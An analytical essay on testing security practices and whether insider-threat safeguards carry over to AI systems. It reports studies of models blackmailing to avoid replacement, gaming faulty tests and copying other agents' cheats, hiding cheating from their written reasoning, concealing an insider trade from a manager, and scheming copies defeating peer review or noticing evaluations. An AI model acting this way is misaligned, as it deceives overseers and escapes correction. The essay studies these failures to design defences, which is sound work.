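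Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be specific. A claim about what happens "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is useless, because its defenders can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) objects to making refutation the test of good research. It was a reply to a later survey, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, but the objection also applies to the 2016 paper. Spring and colleagues say that philosophers of science gave up on this standard decades ago. They point out that biologists and sociologists mostly explain how things work rather than propose universal laws that a single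 exception could overturn, and that meteorology is respected as a science even though meteorologists can't create hurricanes on demand. They want security researchers to draw on case studies, natural experiments and models as well as randomised trials.

They are right that a researcher can learn about a safeguard without trying to refute it. This matters for insider threats, where trials are hard to arrange. But their reply doesn't answer Herley's practical complaint. If a security manager can't say what evidence would count against a safeguard, neither a trial nor a case study will change the manager's mind.

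*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) offers a more constructive use for counterexamples to mathematical proofs that software is secure. These proofs can fail when the real system differs from the one in the proof. Each successful attack exposes a mistaken assumption, which researchers can then correct. The same method would help with human practices. After a case of sabotage approved by the requester's subordinate, "two-person approval prevents sabotage" might become "two-person approval prevents sabotage if the approver does not report to the person asking". However, this only improves claims that a safeguard is enough, which Herley already accepted that evidence can correct. It doesn't help anyone decide that a safeguard is unnecessary.

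### Measuring phishing training

Phishing training is unusually easy to evaluate because employers can count who clicks in a phishing test. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system's security staff ran eight monthly campaigns in 2023, involving 19,789 employees and ten different emails.

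The staff had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, people who clicked a link saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the comparison group. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. An employer with no comparison group could have sent the holiday email first and the password email months later, then credited training with a 94% drop in clicks. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

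The hospital also required everyone to take a yearly security course. Employees who had just taken it did no better than those who were overdue, after allowing for differences between the emails.

The experiment also measured whether employees did the training. They completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. The trial therefore shows what an employer gets by buying this kind of training, but it is weaker evidence of what training could achieve if people paid attention. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received one without finishing it. But people chose whether to finish, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several static pages did worse than others, perhaps because only people who keep clicking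 get the chance to complete several.

Ho and colleagues' San Diego study covered only one organisation and measured clicks, which do not always lead to breaches. It did not test whether training made employees report suspicious emails sooner, which might be more useful than reducing clicks. The error message may also have taught the comparison group something. Still, an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another company found no benefit at all, so the San Diego result was not an isolated one.

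### Measuring forced password changes

For decades, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. This works only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested that assumption at the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months.

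The university gave the researchers scrambled records of 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the account names. They recovered 31,075 of the passwords, which was enough to analyse 7,752 accounts. They then wrote a program that tried small edits to one of a user's old passwords, such as changing a 1 to a 2. With unlimited guesses, the program found a later password for 41% of the accounts, taking less than three seconds each on average. It could also break 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, which matters because many websites lock an account after a few wrong attempts.

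A forced change would have stopped this program more often than not. Zhang and colleagues still thought the protection too weak to justify the annoyance, and suggested asking people for one much stronger password instead. Their figures could be too high, because they left out accounts whose passwords they couldn't recover, or too low, because a better program would guess more. The study shows that the practice often failed to serve its purpose, but they did not count break-ins, so it doesn't show how much harm followed.

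NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now prohibit organisations from requiring them, but mandate a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. This supports the premise that bad practices get dropped. But routine changes were a staple of computer security for three decades after the US Department of Defense issued its password management guideline in 1985.

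The original advice to change passwords every month may have made some sense when cracking one took months, but computers later became much faster. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the general point that every security claim has a lifetime, because it assumes a particular system and particular kinds of attack. A practice that passed a test in 1985 would have needed retesting by 2000.

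### Field data in favour of a safeguard

Field evidence is sometimes more encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Kweon and colleagues of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Incidents are a much closer measure of harm than clicks, and few studies cover so many organisations.

Nobody assigned the training at random. An organisation with time for training probably also has more money, better software and a larger security team, any of which could explain why it has fewer incidents. Other biases would hide a real benefit. An organisation may step up its training because of a recent breach, and well-trained staff may notice incidents that others miss. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

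The Korean correlation and the San Diego trial don't contradict each other, since general security training might prevent incidents unrelated to phishing. But the trial is stronger evidence on whether a training page stops people from clicking phishing links.

A researcher could better isolate a safeguard's effect with the kind of natural experiment Spring and colleagues recommend. For example, a regulator might require the safeguard only at companies with more than 500 employees. Companies with 480 and 520 employees are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their insurance claims after the rule takes effect would be decent evidence of whether the safeguard works. The evidence would be stronger if the insurer checked which companies had complied.

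Researchers can sometimes check directly how a safeguard works. Ho and colleagues suggest that hospitals might do better to spend their money on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They did not test this in their trial, but anyone can build a fake login page and see whether the password manager fills in the password. If it doesn't, that would justify some confidence in the safeguard against that particular attack, even without incident data.

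### What agreement between organisations is worth

How strongly a practice's popularity suggests that it works depends on how many organisations adopted it independently. Suppose an organisation is twice as likely to adopt a practice that works as one that doesn't. If ten organisations adopted it independently, the odds that it works would rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If one organisation adopted it and the other nine copied, the odds would only double.

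Even this overstates the evidence, because it assumes organisations can tell whether a practice works. If feedback is so poor that they are equally likely to adopt a good practice and a bad one, each adoption multiplies the odds that the practice works by 1, so even a thousand adoptions provide no evidence that it does.

Phishing training is a good example of agreement that comes from a common source. The US health department recommends yearly training and monthly phishing tests to all medium and large healthcare organisations. Regulations and insurers' guidelines also encourage training, and a multibillion-dollar industry sells it. UC San Diego Health bought its annual course from KnowBe4 and its phishing tests from Proofpoint, both large suppliers. Two hospitals with identical programmes may simply have followed the same recommendation and bought from the same suppliers.

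The similar insider defences at the IT company and the defence organisation are better evidence, because the two had not previously discussed them with each other. Their staff may still have learned from the same textbooks or worked for the same employers. Even if each organisation developed its defences independently, that is better evidence that they had the same problem and found the same answer plausible than that the answer worked.

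Experts from different organisations agree less than one might expect. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice to ordinary users was most important. An individual expert may also change his mind quickly. Herley recalls that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, took a public position on whether websites should hide passwords as people type them, then wrote a week later that he had probably been wrong.

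A researcher who hears about the same practice at several companies should therefore ask each of them where it came from. A company's use of the practice is stronger evidence that it works if no auditor, insurer or supplier asked for it and the company has kept paying for it, because that shows at least that somebody there believes it works.

### Testing the limit on reviewers' time

A researcher can test a practice by stating the claim so that evidence could disprove it, asking practitioners who did not supply it whether they agree, looking for counterexamples, and then running an experiment or exercise. The advice to spend only a third of the week on monitoring suits this approach well because managers can vary people's schedules, and reviewers make so many decisions that results won't take years.

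The advice is only that the limit prevents burnout, and almost any result would fit that claim. A more testable version would be: "In a security operations centre where most alerts are false, analysts who spend a third of their week on alerts for three months will miss half as many planted warning signs as analysts who spend all week on them." This version specifies the setting, the period and the size of the effect. If both groups miss about the same number, the claim is wrong for centres of that kind.

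The figure came from managers, so the researcher should check it with analysts, preferably at organisations where those managers never worked. Practitioners will contradict a specific statement if they get the chance, as they did in Woods and colleagues' online workshop. To test whether the analysts are being agreeable, the researcher could tell half of them that the recommended limit is a third of the week and the other half that it is two-thirds, then explain the deception afterwards. If both halves say that the figure matches their experience, their agreement is very weak evidence. The researcher should also ask to see rosters, because a centre with an official limit may ignore it whenever someone is ill.

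Counterexamples could come from centres where people monitor alerts all week and still do well in tests, or from centres that limit monitoring hours but missed something serious. With a limit, someone who reviews alerts for only a day and a half each week may get out of practice or lose track of a case between shifts. If several centres report this, the claim may need a minimum number of hours as well as a maximum.

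A researcher could then assign analysts to the two schedules at random. Suppose full-time reviewers miss 20% of planted warning signs and the others miss 10%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 200 planted signs in each group, or ten for each analyst if each group had 20 analysts. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because one careless analyst could account for many of the misses. Few centres employ 40 analysts (the supercomputing institute had nine staff), so several centres would have to take part.

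The phishing trial suggests some precautions. Both groups should get the same planted signs, since some will be much harder to spot than others, and should receive alerts at the same hourly rate. The researcher should record the hours people work, because the schedule could seem ineffective when people simply didn't follow it. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and analysts would need the same promise. Someone outside the experiment should also check the real alerts, in case the planted ones distract people from an attack.

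If the limit halved the number of misses, that would be evidence that it improves detection, but the researcher would still have to argue separately that better detection means less harm. That argument is fairly easy to make when an analyst's decision triggers the response. If the limit made no difference, its supporters might say that burnout takes a year to develop. They could be right, but they should say so before the experiment starts, so that the experiment can run for a year.

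## Whether practices for people carry over to AI systems

A practice that stops dishonest employees may do nothing about a dishonest AI system. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders in detail. Martin used to head the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute with more than 20 years in cyber security.

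They argue that a single set of variables can describe both human and AI insiders.

| Variable | Human insiders | AI insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentionality | Some know that what they are doing is illicit, and others don't | Harmful behaviour may come from the design or the instructions, or emerge without either calling for it |
| External influence | A foreign state may direct or coerce them | An attacker may manipulate them |
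| Covertness | The best may never be found | They may be even harder to find, partly because their training data may include every known insider case |
| Timing | Most known insiders turn after joining | They may be harmful on arrival, or become so after new data or edited instructions |
| Access | They tend to collect more of it over time | They usually start with more data, and might persuade a manager to grant more |
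| Vulnerability | Fraudsters and spies exploit their emotions | People can manipulate them too, in ways researchers understand less well |
| Physicality | They can damage equipment or hurt people directly | Most have to act through other systems, though this is changing |
| Accountability | Courts can punish them | Nobody agrees who should answer for the harm |

Researchers could use these variables to code AI incidents much as CERT codes human ones. But two insiders with the same value for every variable can still need different safeguards.

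Martin and Mercer divide the safeguards into measures that an organisation takes before trusting someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. They concede that none of the usual checks on job applicants applies directly to an AI system. The nearest equivalent of a CV is a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results. The data that a model trained on might stand in for a person's associates, and a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record. These substitutes seem weaker than the originals, because the company selling the model writes the model card, and a record of one version's misconduct may be of little use in predicting how the next version will behave.

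Martin and Mercer themselves warn in the article that people and AI systems differ so much that any comparison is dangerous. Biologists learned long ago to be careful about ascribing human traits to animals, but they also found that some animals have traits once thought uniquely human. Martin and Mercer want to use the comparison with people in the same spirit, as a source of hypotheses. They also warn against reading motives into misleading answers. In one example, a model traded shares on a confidential tip and hid its reason from its manager. They think the model didn't need a humanlike intention to deceive to do this, since it was pursuing its stated goal of making money.

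Martin and Mercer also point out that psychologists have studied people for more than a century but still know little about what leads someone to become an insider, and that no comparable research on AI systems exists.

### The argument for transfer

Someone who wants to apply a workplace practice to AI systems needs four premises:

1. An AI system with legitimate access can do the same kinds of harm as a human insider.
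2. The practice reduces that harm when the insider is a person.
3. It does so by relying on some feature of people or their workplaces, such as fear of dismissal.
4. AI systems, or the settings they work in, share that feature.

The first premise is fairly secure, and it is the one Apollo Research supports when it calls the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". The second is often untested. The fourth is easy to overlook because similar harms seem to call for similar remedies, even though they can have different causes and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

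Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the practice. Limiting access works on AI models as well as on people, because they cannot misuse a database they cannot reach. Several other practices rely on human traits that AI systems lack.

Dismissal is one practice that doesn't carry over directly to AI systems. A company with 100 programmers can fire a saboteur and keep the other 99. If the company instead runs 100 copies of a model and shuts one down for sabotage, the replacement will be another copy of the same model.

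Punishment also discourages employees who are never caught breaking a rule. A model has no career or liberty to lose, and Martin and Mercer suggest aiming deterrence instead at outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI system. A scheming system with long-term goals might still care about losing its access, as Shlegeris argued, but it could respond by waiting for a better opportunity. Retraining is a developer's closest equivalent to punishment, and it can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intent in its reasoning.

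Any practice that needs a person's approval is harder to apply to AI systems because they work so fast. In the company Shlegeris imagined, 1,000 research staff work alongside 100,000 copies of a model, each about 15 times as fast as a person. Suppose each copy makes one sensitive request for every day's worth of human work it completes. The staff would receive 1.5 million requests a day, or 1,500 per person. Someone who spent eight hours a day only reviewing requests would have 19 seconds for each.

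### When two reviewers make the same mistake

A company that can't keep up with the requests could have AI systems review each other. A second reviewer adds less the more often it misses the same things as the first.

If two reviewers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss a given harmful request with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The correlation is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

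| Correlation between misses | Chance that both reviewers miss | Harmful requests approved per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 73 |
| 0.39 | 0.021 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 263 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 500 |

An independent second reviewer cuts harmful approvals by 95%, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's cuts them by less than 50%. Human reviewers are not fully independent either, since they may have had the same training, or one may sign because the other already has. A company that assumes independence is probably too optimistic about its staff as well.

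The 0.39 in the table is the average correlation between two models' errors, as measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how the meanings of the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By a standard formula, the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair.

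Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's work, which they compare to colleagues noticing each other's misconduct. Kohli's results suggest that this helps less than one might hope. Pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more alike in their errors than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers. Human panels did about twice as well on the same measure. However, Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing answers at random from a large pool of annotators, so it may overstate how well reviewers who share an office and a manager would do.

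Classifying sentences is very different from spotting sabotage, but models also make correlated errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so the problem could get worse as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

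Newer models share failures on programming tasks too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 projects, each a chain of 20 requests. All ten failed on the first attempt at 16% of the projects, or about 45. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some projects may be hard for everyone, but a second reviewer would help little with those too. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, which suggests that a 5% miss rate is optimistic.

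Adding a different model as a second reviewer can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another developer together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

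These experiments measured honest mistakes. Shlegeris points out that copies of a model may all be scheming, which makes them compare much worse with people. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both spies is about one in a million. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of being a schemer, and all its copies scheme when it is, the chance that two copies are both schemers is one in 1,000. A reviewer model from another developer would probably help more against scheming than against honest mistakes, because both models would have to be scheming and find a way to cooperate for the review to fail.

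### Differences that help the defender

Dismissing one copy of an AI system is pointless because the other copies share its weights, but for the same reason, a test of one copy is informative about all of them. An employer that stages a fake bribe learns only about the employee who was offered it. Shlegeris told Kelly that an AI system is effectively an employee who lives for a million years, so a company could reasonably spend 1,000 person-years on sting operations against it.

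Martin and Mercer add that models are endlessly patient and that automated tests run very quickly. A tester can also put a model through the same situation twice with one detail changed, whereas an employee would remember the first time. It takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with the confidence used earlier for airport checkpoints. A developer might run that many trials on a model, which an employer couldn't do with a person.

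Those trials are informative only if the model behaves the same way when deployed. Anthropic saw signs in some runs of its simulated deployments that the model had noticed the evaluation, and it could not rule out subtler awareness in the others. It also says that a simulation never perfectly replicates real use. Employees who suspect a sting also behave well, but a company that relies on 300,000 tests depends more on the assumption that the model didn't notice.

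Companies can also impose restrictions on AI systems that would drive human staff away. For example, a company can record everything a model does without causing resignations, though it has to pay for storage and review.

### Giving AI systems a way to raise concerns

Employers offer grievance and escalation channels partly so that people under pressure have an alternative to misusing their access. Wiser Human, an organisation whose founders come from risk management and software engineering, tried the same idea on AI systems. It drew on situational crime prevention, the theory that crime can be reduced by changing what offenders can do and gain, without changing their character.

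Wiser Human tested models in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which a model that faces replacement can blackmail someone. It added measures from insider-risk programmes, such as escalation channels and compliance bulletins, without retraining the models. Across ten models, the best measure reduced the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85%.

That is a very large effect, and the main findings held for all ten models. But they come from one simplified scenario, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the scenario. The remaining 0.85% could also matter at scale. If 100,000 copies each met this situation once and blackmailed at the same rate as in the test, there would be 850 cases.

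An escalation channel helps when a system would accept a legitimate way out of a conflict. It offers little to a system that is secretly working against the company and doesn't want anyone to look into its concerns. Wiser Human presents its measures as a complement to AI control, which seems right. They could reduce the number of incidents that monitoring has to catch, but a company can't assume they will work on the systems that most worry control researchers.

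### Putting one agent in charge of safety

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

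The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the detection target and the cost limit.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, was effective for three models but gave uneven results for the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

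The transcripts show that teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but for much less of the gap on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The equivalent of the safety lead was an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an AI judge gave teams with an ethics lead higher ethics scores than a single agent. This somewhat supports applying Kelly's advice about independent insider threat teams to AI systems.

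But all the agents in these experiments were trying to cooperate. If a company suspects that its model is scheming, making one copy the safety lead would give that copy permission to change everything. A security manager would normally separate the power to inspect work from the power to alter it, and that seems safer here. A human safety lead would also avoid the problem, but the work could then go no faster than a person can manage.

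### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid studied what happens when agents see each other break a rule. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it, and instructed them not to use tricks to pass a test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

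When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Official approval also affected agents that had not seen anyone cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Catching the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line to the record announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Employers publicise punishments to discourage other staff, but a notice to AI agents may be counterproductive if it also shows them the method. Vaid suggests testing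 whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

Early warnings from honest agents worked better. When the record contained one cheat that the system had neither accepted nor rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A company that wants its agents to report problems should therefore pass those reports to the other agents before it approves the work.

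The experiments also suggest a remedy that employers don't have, which is to replace an agent with a fresh copy. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Replacing a copy may remove a habit it picked up at work, but it can't correct a fault in the weights.

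These results come from one kind of programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy cheats.

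### The objection that AI is a tool

Some IT practitioners reject the comparison with employees. One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that AI is a tool without intentions, the next step in automation after scripts and macros. In this commenter's view, companies already know how to restrict automated processes, and thinking of a program as an employee may tempt them to give it an employee's access. Another commenter pointed out that an AI system can ask permission for each item of data it needs, even a thousand times, whereas a person would quit a job that required this.

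Martin and Mercer's warnings about reading motives into a model's output give this objection some support. But the comparison doesn't depend on motives, because insider risk includes unwitting harm. An organisation can therefore treat an AI system as an insider without deciding whether it wants anything. An insider has broad access, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do with that access.

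Scripts and macros are much more predictable than AI agents. A macro runs the same steps regardless of what is running alongside it, while Vaid's agents behaved differently when one label in a shared file changed. The agents also broke a rule in their instructions, which counts against another claim in the same discussion, that companies can explicitly enforce an AI system's alignment.

The objection is still good advice about access. If a job needs only a few fixed operations, a company can restrict the AI system to them, as it would any other tool. The company needs insider practices for jobs that can't be reduced to a few fixed operations. Shlegeris and his critics disagreed about how many of those jobs there will be.

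### Which practices transfer

Practices that limit what an insider can do, whatever the insider wants, carry over well to AI systems. Examples include restricted interfaces, protected backups, and logs that a separate team controls. The reasoning behind them stays the same, though companies would have to apply them to many more accounts and to systems that may be better than employees at finding gaps.

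Practices that rely on a person's history or prospects transfer poorly. Background checks look for debts and convictions that a model doesn't have, and the threat of dismissal relies on the person having a career. Two-person approval also transfers poorly if both reviewers are copies of the same model. It keeps much of its value if one reviewer is a human who receives few enough requests to review each one carefully.

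The results are hardest to predict for practices that try to influence an insider's choices, such as escalation channels, warnings and notices about past offenders. These can affect AI systems far more than similar measures affect people. Phishing training reduced hospital employees' clicks by 1.7 percentage points, while Wiser Human's best measure reduced blackmail by about 38. But the effects vary between models and between tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender. A company that tests such a practice on one job should therefore retest it before relying on it for another job, and whenever it changes the model.
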